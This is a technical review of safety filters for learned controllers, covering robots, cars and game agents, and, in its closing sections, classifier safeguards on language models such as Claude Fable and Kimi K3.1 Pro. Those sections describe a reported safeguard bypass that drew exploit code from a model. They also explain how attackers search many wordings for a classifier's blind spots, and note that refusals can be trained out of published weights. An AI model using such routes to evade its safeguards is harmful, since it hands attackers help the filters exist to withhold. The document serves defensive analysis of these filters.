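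| Demonstrations and filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Drawer, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, filter off | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal, filter on | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Diverse, filter on | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Multi, filter on | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The paper's main claim, a rise from 0 to as much as 90 per cent, comes from comparing an unfiltered model with a filtered one. With the filter on in both cases, varied demonstrations still raised safe success on the drawer task from 5 to 90 per cent for π0.5 and from 40 to 90 per cent for GR00T. The gaps between Diverse and Multi are at most four runs out of 20 and could be due to chance.

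Adding the filter to π0.5 without changing its training eliminated collisions, but the model then rarely completed its tasks. Its success rate, regardless of collisions, fell from 30 to 5 per cent on the sponge task and from 45 to 5 per cent on the drawer task. The filter impaired GR00T less, and GR00T's success rate on the sponge task even rose slightly.

Variety mattered more than the amount of data. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still succeeded safely in 50 to 60 per cent of sponge runs after varied training, compared with 5 per cent after normal training. Success also rose when the same number of demonstrations showed more ways round the obstacle. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. After training on 100 Multi demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 normal demonstrations of the drawer task, the model closed the drawer safely in 65 per cent of runs.

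The researchers then changed the obstacles' size, type and location. In all of these tests, varied demonstrations still beat normal ones by at least 20 percentage points. The Diverse demonstrations, which included no obstacles, sometimes did better than Multi.

Varied training did not remove the need for the filter. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80 per cent of runs after Diverse training and 65 per cent after Multi training. With unfamiliar obstacles, those figures fell to 50 and 35 per cent. With the filter on, π0.5 had no collisions in any of these tests.

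### Why broader demonstrations help

Huang and colleagues support their method with a short proof. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the normal demonstrations, p_v the distribution in the varied ones, and p_f the distribution that the robot meets when the filter is on. Let D measure the difference between two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they do not overlap. If a fraction β of the demonstrations is varied, the combined distribution p_c satisfies

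D(p_c, p_f) ≤ (1 − β) D(p₀, p_f) + β D(p_v, p_f).

In the main experiments, β was 150/200, or 0.75. If the normal demonstrations were 1.6 away from the filtered states and the varied ones were 0.8 away, the combined set would be at most 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.0 away. The combined set is closer than the normal demonstrations whenever the varied ones are.

The proof does not show which variations engineers should record. They can't measure p_f in advance because it depends on the model, the filter and the surroundings. The proof also assumes p_f is fixed, although a retrained model may propose different movements and so reach different states. Better coverage does not guarantee success, because the model still has to learn the right action in each state.

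### Fitting the policy to the filter, or the filter to the policy

In all three experiments, the policy learns during training what usually follows from its own actions, but a filter added later substitutes other actions. On the drone and the robot dogs, the policy can keep proposing a move that no longer works. On the arm, the correction can also put the robot in a situation that its model never encountered in training.

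The size of the loss therefore depends on how often the filter intervenes and how unfamiliar the results are to the policy. In one test in *FAITH*, adding a simple filter to a finished walking policy for a simulated humanoid raised the share of safe runs from 80.4 to 99.7 per cent and reduced the return by only 3 per cent. The filter adjusted the commanded speed and direction, not the joint movements. The policy had trained to follow such commands, so the corrected ones were probably similar to those it had already seen. A more cautious setting of the same filter reduced the return by 14 per cent.

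Training with the filter addresses the mismatch most directly, because the policy learns with the corrections it will receive in use. For a single machine with a perfect filter, the optimality theorem shows that this need not reduce performance. But the filter has to exist before training ends, and training needs an environment where the policy can run with it. The policy also adapts to that particular filter, which matters if engineers later replace the filter.

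Broad training suits a company that buys a general-purpose model or does not yet know which filter it will use. Demonstrators need only guess which way the filter's corrections will push the robot. For an arm that must get round an obstacle, the obvious choices are left, right and over. Useful variations would be harder to list for a walking robot, whose filter may change a dozen joint movements at once.

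Engineers can also choose a filter that suits the policy they already have. The drone's multi-step filter does this by predicting what the controller will propose. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) designed a filter that slows or stops a robot arm along its intended path instead of pushing it aside. They also gave the policy no direct measurement of speed, so that slowing down would not give it unfamiliar inputs. When the arm sorted blocks beside a person, it succeeded in 80 per cent of runs with this filter and 43 per cent with one based on a control barrier function. Braking works when the person will soon move away, but if an obstacle stays in the path, as in Huang and colleagues' tests, the arm would stop in front of it and never finish.

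Huang and colleagues did not train a model with the filter on, so their results do not show whether broad demonstrations work as well as practice with the filter. They also used only one filter design, so the main attraction of broad training, that it should work with whatever filter is added later, remains untested.

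## Loosening or replacing the filter under a trained policy

Engineers often change a filter after training, for example because users complain about needless braking, the machine gets new tyres, or a test shows that the safety margin was too small. They usually leave the policy unchanged because retraining is expensive. Oh and colleagues point out that one filter can serve any number of policies, as long as the machine's behaviour and the definition of failure stay the same. The reverse is not true, because their optimality result covers a policy only under the filter it trained with.

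### Four kinds of change

A trained policy stays safe under a new filter if that filter is valid, even if the two perform the task badly together. The kind of change made to the filter determines what becomes uncertain.

| Change | Safety, with the new filter on | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter | Holds if the new filter is valid; in doubt if it relies on a learned fallback | In doubt, because the filter blocks moves the policy counts on |
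| Looser but still valid | Holds | In doubt where the policy enters unfamiliar states |
| Looser and invalid | In doubt | In doubt, though it may appear to improve |
| Same safe set, different correction | Holds if the new correction works everywhere in that set | In doubt, because the policy's proposals now have different results |

A tighter filter also needs a safe starting point. A car doing 19 m/s at 40 m from a barrier is inside the safe set if it can brake at 5 m/s², but not if it can brake only at 4 m/s². Engineers should therefore change the filter while the machine is at rest.

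If a looser filter allows every action that the old one allowed, it could have changed only the past runs in which the old filter intervened. Every other run would have gone exactly the same way, because the new filter would not have intervened either. In the Neural Simplex study, the retrained rover needed its fallback in 8 of 1,000 runs, so a looser filter could have changed at most those eight. If a policy triggered its filter in every run, a looser filter could have changed any of them.

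### Relaxing the car's braking assumption

Suppose engineers design the car's filter for braking of 4 m/s² and train the policy with it. At 40 m from the barrier, the filter allows √(2 × 4 × 40), or 17.9 m/s. The engineers later measure 5 m/s² on a dry road and update the filter, which now allows 20 m/s at that distance. The limit rises by about 12 per cent at every distance. A policy that has learned to drive as fast as the filter permits will now reach speeds that it did not reach at the same distances in training.

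If the brakes always deliver 5 m/s², the new filter is valid. The policy may drive clumsily at 19 m/s, but the filter will still stop the car. If a wet road reduces braking to 4.5 m/s², the new filter is no longer valid.

| Actual braking | Stopping distance from 17.9 m/s (old limit) | Stopping distance from 20 m/s (new limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 32.0 m | 40.0 m |
| 4.5 m/s² | 35.6 m | 44.4 m: hits the barrier at 6.3 m/s |
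| 4 m/s² | 40.0 m | 50.0 m: hits the barrier at 8.9 m/s |

The old margin was large enough for a wet road, even if nobody had chosen it for that purpose. Tests on a dry road would make it look unnecessary.

The crash also depends on the policy. It happens only if the filter is invalid and the policy drives as fast as the filter allows. A policy that had learned to keep to 17 m/s at that distance would stop in 32.1 m on the wet road under either filter. Until the road is wet, the looser filter's only effect is that the car arrives sooner. Similarly, in the *FAITH* test with a moving point, loosening a filter raised the return even though every run broke the safety rule.

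### Tightening a filter with a learned fallback

Tightening the filter can make the system less safe if the fallback is a neural network. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) simulated a car overtaking another while a third approached in the opposite lane. A hand-written controller drove straight on without avoiding the other cars. The researchers trained five filters for it, which differed only in their random seeds. Each had a learned fallback and a network that estimated how safe a state was.

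During training, the fallback took over when the estimated safety of the next state fell to zero. The researchers then used 10,000 simulated states to measure how much each network overestimated safety, and subtracted a margin to compensate, so the fallback took over earlier than it had in training. The table shows the results for margins meant to cover the overestimate 94 per cent of the time.

| Filter | Margin | Runs with a violation, out of 50 |
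|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 11 |

Violations did not fall steadily when the researchers increased the filter's margins, even though larger margins should make a filter safer. The researchers give two likely reasons. The first is that fifty runs is a small sample. The second is that the fallback was trained mainly in states where the controller was about to enter danger, so it could behave unpredictably when it took over earlier, in states it had rarely seen.

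In the table, violations rise with the margin, which fits the second explanation but does not prove it. A filter gets a large margin because its network badly overestimated safety, so filter 2 may have been the worst trained. The second explanation would not apply to a fallback that only brakes, because braking works at least as well from further away.

Tabbara and colleagues also combined the five filters. The combination intervened only when all five classified the next state as unsafe, and then used the fallback with the best safety estimate at each step. It had two violations in 50 runs, close to the best single filter's count, and didn't require knowing in advance which filter was best.

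Because the new threshold changes which states the car visits, the researchers certify the finished system separately. They run it from N new starting points and count k failures. The chance that the next run is safe, averaged over possible test samples, is at least (N − k)/(N + 1). With two failures in 50 runs, this lower bound is 48/51, or about 94 per cent. It applies only to the tested combination of controller, filter and threshold.

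### Frozen cruise-control policies

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, changed the filter but not the policies. They simulated 12 cruise controllers, 11 of them learned from recorded data, each following a car that braked or drove in stop-and-go traffic. Some runs added weight to the controlled car, a slope, or both along with a weaker engine and brakes. They tested each filter in 2,400 runs of up to 50 seconds. A run counted as safe if the controlled car never collided and always kept a gap of at least 3 m plus the distance it would cover in 1.5 seconds.

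| Filter | Safe runs, out of 2,400 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,001 |
| Control barrier function, one model of the car | 1,785 |
| Eight models, fixed margin for prediction error | 2,133 |
| Eight models, margin and models updated while driving | 2,262 |
| Control barrier function, eight models | 2,375 |

Without a filter, 904 runs ended in a collision, compared with none under any of the four filters. The remaining failures were gaps that were too short. The updating filter was safer than the one-model filter even though it intervened less often, in 6.63 per cent of steps rather than 8.11 per cent. A filter that intervenes often can therefore be correcting the wrong things or acting too late.

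These filters differ in several ways, but another comparison changed only the margin, which is roughly the extra gap the filter requires. Fewer runs were safe when the margin was smaller, and the filter therefore looser. With a margin of 45 cm, 320 of 360 runs were safe, compared with 277 at about 9 cm and 249 with no margin.

In a larger test of the 9 cm margin, 110 of 2,400 runs changed from unsafe to safe and one changed from safe to unsafe. The car followed its target speed almost as closely as before, though its acceleration became slightly less smooth.

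Zhou and colleagues set the 9 cm margin by measuring the model's prediction errors over 500 single steps and choosing a value that covered 90 per cent of them. A guarantee for a whole run has to account for the largest error in that run, which was more than four times as large under hard braking. Engineers have to measure that error with the filter on. If they then widen the margin to match, the car drives differently and the errors change, so the measurement no longer applies. According to Zhou and colleagues, such a change "requires fresh calibration or another bound". Even changing the units in which the filter measures its errors requires recalibration.

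The old calibration may still work in practice, but the researchers could know this only by testing again. When they changed the margin but kept the old whole-run error limits, the limits held in 164 of 180 runs, compared with 165 before the change.

### Action masks removed or replaced

The cruise-control policies had not trained under any of these filters, so the study does not show how a policy adapted to one filter performs under another. Direct tests of this seem rare. Cinun and Hu, for example, tested four navigation policies with their own filters on and off, but did not swap the filters.

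The closest evidence comes from computer games. An *action mask* sets the probability of certain actions to zero before the policy chooses. Those actions would usually waste a turn rather than cause damage, but the mask limits the policy's experience much as a safety filter does.

In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained policies to gather resources in a strategy game with invalid actions masked, then removed the mask. They also trained policies with a penalty for invalid actions instead of a mask.

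| Map size | Return with the mask | Return after removing it | Best return from penalty training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 40.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 0.5 |

Removing the mask more than halved the return on the two largest maps, where only about two of the hundreds of squares the policy could pick were usable. The policy spent most of its turns on invalid choices, but it still did far better than policies trained with a penalty, which hardly learned the task except on the smallest map.

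Huang and Ontañón show that training makes no direct change to an action's score while the action is masked, so the policy never learns to avoid it. Loosening a safety filter can cause the same problem, because the policy has never experienced the results of the newly permitted actions.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme effect in Craftax, a game with 43 actions. One type of network scored 45.6 with its mask and −0.9 without it. The published table lists the −0.9 under "predicted" masks, but these networks had not learned to predict a mask, so a useless substitute mask may have caused part of the drop.

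They also trained part of the network to predict which actions were valid and used its predictions in place of the true mask. When training concentrated on the predictions that were hardest to get right, switching to the predicted mask lowered the score from 45.0 to 21.2. The score fell only from 48.8 to 43.2 when training concentrated on errors that would change the policy's choice. Zabounidis and colleagues stress rare but essential actions, such as going down a staircase. Blocking one such action can ruin the task, even if the replacement filter is right almost everywhere else.

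### The same safe set with a different correction

In the junction example, the filter corrected "forward" to a detour worth 1 point. If engineers replace it with a filter that stops the robot, which earns nothing, the safe set is the same and the robot still never goes over the ledge. But a policy that proposes "forward" with probability p, and the detour otherwise, now earns 1 − p. Its return falls from 1 to 0 if it always proposes "forward", but stays at 1 if it has learned to always propose the detour.

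Römer and colleagues came close to testing this when they ran the same robot-arm policies with different filters. Braking the arm clearly worked better than pushing it aside on the real robot, and the advantage was much larger in simulation. Across three tasks with a ball moving over the table, the arm succeeded in 69 per cent of runs with the braking filter and 4 per cent with the filter that pushed it aside. With a simpler braking filter, which planned one movement at a time instead of a sequence, it succeeded in 41 per cent. These policies had trained without any filter, so a policy trained to expect sideways pushes might handle them better.

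Replacing the filter can also make the system less safe, because the new correction may not work everywhere the old one did. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from an obstacle, can't stop in time if it can brake at 5 m/s² at most, but it may be able to steer around the obstacle. A filter that swerves could therefore allow that state. If engineers replace it with one that only brakes, they must also shrink the safe set to the states from which the car can stop.

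### Testing every policy with every filter

Testing a new filter with one policy is not enough, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) illustrates. The study ran two robot policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and one by imitation, with no filter and with each of three filters.

| Filter | Reinforcement learning: failed / unfinished | Imitation: failed / unfinished |
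|---|---|---|
| None | 41% / 1% | 44% / 4% |
| SafeOnly | 28% / 1% | 38% / 12% |
| LatentSafe | 30% / 1% | 51% / 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% / 8% | 15% / 28% |

LatentSafe reduced failures for one policy and increased them for the other. UNISafe was the safest with both policies, but it left more than a quarter of the imitation policy's runs unfinished, which a count of failures alone would not show.

A test plan for a filter change could work as follows:

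1. Test the current policy, any retrained candidate and a deliberately reckless policy. For the car, the reckless policy would always request full throttle, which checks whether the filter is valid without help from the policy.
2. Run each policy with the old filter, with the new one and, in a simulator, with none.
3. Include the worst conditions that the system may meet, such as wet roads and worn brakes.
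4. Give every combination the same starting points and the same chance events, so that each run has a direct counterpart.
5. Record accidents, interventions, unfinished tasks and the smallest safety margin in each run.

Matched runs make small differences easier to detect. In the cruise-control test of the 9 cm margin, 110 of the 111 runs whose outcome changed went from unsafe to safe, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

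Intervention counts from different filters are not directly comparable, because a tighter filter also blocks harmless actions. Engineers should therefore also judge all proposed actions by one fixed standard. For the car, this could be the distance left after an emergency stop on the worst permitted road.

### Retraining, wider training and gradual release

Retraining the policy under the new filter is the most direct remedy. If that filter is perfect and stays fixed, the optimality theorem applies again. Retraining can start from the old policy, but it produces a new policy that engineers have to test.

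Developers who expect to adjust the filter often can train the policy across a range of settings. The car's filter could use a different braking figure in each training run, from 3.5 to 5.5 m/s². The policy should receive that figure as an input. Otherwise, the same proposed action in what looks like the same situation will have different results, and the policy can only learn a compromise between the settings. Once the figure is part of the state, the filter is again a fixed function of the state and the action, as the theorem requires.

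Learned filters need similar variety, and Tabbara and colleagues propose training them on data collected with different switching thresholds. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), which calibrates when a robot should decline to act, recommends calibrating over a slightly wider range of settings than engineers expect to use. The paper's limit on violations was 5 per cent. When one setting, calibrated up to 0.20, rose to 0.21, the violation rate reached 5.4 per cent, and at 0.30 it was 11.2 per cent. The varied demonstrations that Huang and colleagues recorded may serve the same purpose for imitation policies.

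Engineers can also introduce the change gradually. They can first run the new filter in the background and compare its decisions with those of the old one, which stays in control. They can find false alarms and software faults this way, but they can't learn how the policy drives at 19 m/s, because the old filter never lets the car go that fast there. They can then loosen the limit in stages. Raising the braking figure from 4 to 4.25 m/s² increases the permitted speed at 40 m from 17.9 to only 18.4 m/s. Before each new stage, engineers can check the interventions and the braking measured on real roads. A gradual release does not make an invalid filter safe, and engineers would learn nothing about wet roads from a month of dry weather.

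### What a change means for an existing approval

ASTM's standard makes it easy to upgrade the unverified controller because the safety argument depends on the parts around it. The filter is one of those parts, so changing a single number in it can matter more to the approval than replacing the controller's whole neural network.

The car's safety argument used to rely on the brakes delivering at least 4 m/s² wherever the car may drive. The new filter relies on at least 5 m/s², and measurements on dry roads do not show that the brakes can deliver this on wet ones. The engineers could keep the old figure, or restrict the car to dry roads if it can detect wet ones. They can reuse the evidence about computing time and the fallback's software if neither has changed.

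Changing the filter means that evidence about the policy needs to be reviewed, even though the policy is the same. A looser filter lets the policy into new states, where it may make unsafe proposals more often and the monitor may miss more of them. Test hours under the old filter, such as the 3,000 in the earlier aircraft example, may therefore no longer count as evidence. A tighter filter triggers the fallback more often, which can matter if the fallback was approved as a rarely used emergency measure.

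If the filter is learned, replacing the policy can also require the approval to be revisited. In *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)*, a safety score trained on one robot policy's actions worked poorly on another's, and its guarantee held only 42 per cent of the time. The easy upgrades that ASTM's standard allows therefore suit filters whose safety evidence does not depend on a particular policy, such as a stopping-distance rule.

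## Language models: classifiers with a weaker fallback, and open weights without them

Developers of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, also adjust the filter around a finished model. The American company Anthropic tightened and loosened the filter around its Claude Fable models several times between June and September 2026. The main danger is misuse, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. People reach Fable through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run, so every request can pass through a filter. The Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not count on a filter staying in place and removed hacking material from the training data instead.

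### What triggers Fable's fallback

Fable's filter consists of *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests and answers. When one flags a request or answer, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time of the launch, responds instead and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

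The classifiers cover four subjects, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* sets out:

- **Cyberattacks**, including writing malware and exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.
- **Biology and chemistry**, especially "dual-use" work that could serve medicine or weapons, such as virology and toxicology.
- **Distillation**, or collecting the model's answers in bulk to train a rival model.
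- **AI development**, limited to a few tasks such as designing AI chips.

The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. A classifier can also interrupt an answer partway through.

Users could not see the safeguards on AI development at first, but Anthropic apologised within days and turned them into visible fallbacks. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust than an invisible one, which can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as the company refined the classifiers.

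In Anthropic's apps, a conversation that falls back to Opus stays there until the user switches back, much as a person had to re-enable the advanced controller in early versions of Simplex. Switching back may not help, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. Developers who build on Fable through its API get no fallback unless they set one up.

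Anthropic does not say in its launch post whether the classifiers were running while it trained Fable, but it did train the model itself to decline some dangerous requests. It also offers the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted for vetted users, so it deploys one policy with two filter settings.

### What false alarms cost users

Users varied widely around the 5 per cent average. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus, so a biologist might hardly have used Fable, while a lawyer might never have seen a fallback.

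When safeguards divert a request to a weaker model, the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled itself on a test called Agents' Last Exam. The pass rate was 17.6 per cent on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0 per cent overall. If the overall figure is a simple average across tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15 per cent of them. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the five-point gap is only a rough measure of how much the diversion lowers performance.

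Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, allows a better comparison. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from Anthropic, reports scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, of 55.8 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 60.9 per cent for Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The filter therefore seems to have lowered the score on a test of ordinary technical work by about a twelfth, though some of the difference could be chance.

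To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any answer begins. It does not charge for requests blocked at that stage in other categories.

False alarms can also drive customers away, just as pilots would have switched off a collision system after one false pull-up. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)).

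### Tightening in June, loosening in August and September

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Like assuming weak brakes in the car's filter, the margin leaves room for error, so a request that narrowly gets past the classifier should still be harmless.

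Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

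In August Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. It consulted experts and rewrote the classifier's *constitution*, the written rules that separate permitted from blocked content, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks in testing. Most of the earlier fallbacks must therefore have involved requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable, such as questions about symptoms or lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, now Opus 5.

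Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1. Users may now search for software vulnerabilities with it but not develop exploits, and Anthropic expects about 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session in its coding tool. Finding vulnerabilities was the main behaviour in the Amazon report and had helped to take the model offline in June, but Anthropic allowed it by September. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still has strong cyber and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

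A looser filter can let a robot's policy reach states it has never encountered. This is less of a concern with language models, because Anthropic can study the unfiltered model before it changes a classifier. The greater risk is that the changed classifier will allow requests that the old margin correctly blocked.

### The price of running the classifiers

A robot's filter must finish each check within milliseconds. Anthropic's classifiers can take longer, but they have to screen a huge volume of traffic, so the burden they add is mostly extra computing.

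In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested an early version of its filter that used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic reported that this version added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A first check uses the language model's internal signals to screen all traffic, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing. Anthropic reported that the system added about 1 per cent to computing and refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

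These figures should not be applied to Fable, because the earlier classifiers concentrated on weapons such as chemical and biological ones, while Fable's cover whole fields of ordinary work. The units also differ, since Anthropic counts Fable's fallbacks by session rather than by request. At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent per request, a session would need about 100 requests to have a 5 per cent chance of containing a refusal. Most sessions are probably much shorter, so Fable's launch classifiers must have fired far more often per request than the earlier ones.

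The safeguards also reduced privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, even for business customers, to detect attacks spread over many requests. It relaxed this policy with Fable 5.1, and eligible customers can now use the model without data retention while Anthropic introduces a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure.

### How far the comparison with Simplex goes

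Like Simplex, Fable's safeguards combine a separate check with a less capable fallback. Anthropic can change the check without retraining the model, as it did in August.

But Simplex needs a recoverable region, and a conversation has none. Whether an explanation of a virus is dangerous depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next, and none of that is visible in the text. Opus is the safer choice because it can give an attacker less help, not because it can recover from danger as a braking car does. Nobody has proved that its answers are harmless, and it has its own safety systems, which may block the request again. The fallback to Opus is more like NASA's runway tracker, which first switches from one unverified network to another, than like Simplex.

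The induction behind Simplex doesn't work without a safe set. The monitor is also statistical, and Anthropic acknowledges that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that making a model fully resistant to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past its safeguards, is probably impossible.

A statistical monitor is weaker against an adversary than its average performance suggests. Attackers search for a classifier's blind spots, unlike the gusts of wind that an aircraft monitor has to handle. If a classifier misses one harmful request in 1,000 and the misses are independent, someone who tries 1,000 different wordings has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and can then reuse the wording that worked. Anthropic therefore says it aims to make jailbreaks take enough time and effort that it can detect them before people use them at scale. The stored traffic serves this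 purpose and has no counterpart in the Simplex proof.

### Why a filter cannot travel with published weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A classifier is a separate program that works only if whoever runs the model also runs the classifier. A developer can include one with the download or require it in the licence, but has no technical way to make users run it, and the people most likely to misuse the model have the most reason not to.

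The Kimi models already run both with and without a safety filter. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3.1 Pro's predecessor on Moonshot's service, with Moonshot's filter active, and on another company's computers, where the official weights ran without such a filter.

 

Protection therefore has to be in the weights. One option is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but UK and US government testers found that K3's built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, TechInformed reports. Someone who has the weights can also train the refusals away. The other option is to leave the dangerous skill out of the model as far as possible.

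### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training. During that training, Moonshot noticed the model steadily improving at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier's summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company attributed this to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

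Moonshot then compared versions on an internal test that requires a model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

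The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But they removed only a sixth of the 57 points that the extra training had added to its score. Much of the skill probably comes from general coding ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

Removing training data adds nothing to the cost of running the model and causes no false alarms, but Moonshot's cuts weaken the model for defenders and attackers equally. Anthropic can give Mythos to a vetted security team and Fable to everyone else. Anthropic could also change its safeguards after release, and had a new classifier in place within three weeks of the export controls. Because Moonshot published the weights, it cannot recall a copy of K3.1 Pro once someone has downloaded it, and someone with suitable data and computing power could train the missing material back in.

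Moonshot did not want open weights to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that open models help defenders, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

The argument about rivals is weaker than it looks if it compares the models' abilities without their filters, because attackers care about what the public version of a model will do. Anthropic reports that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's own tests of exploitation and other offensive tasks. Moonshot used different tests, but anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets the ability behind its 81 per cent score without a classifier to block its use.
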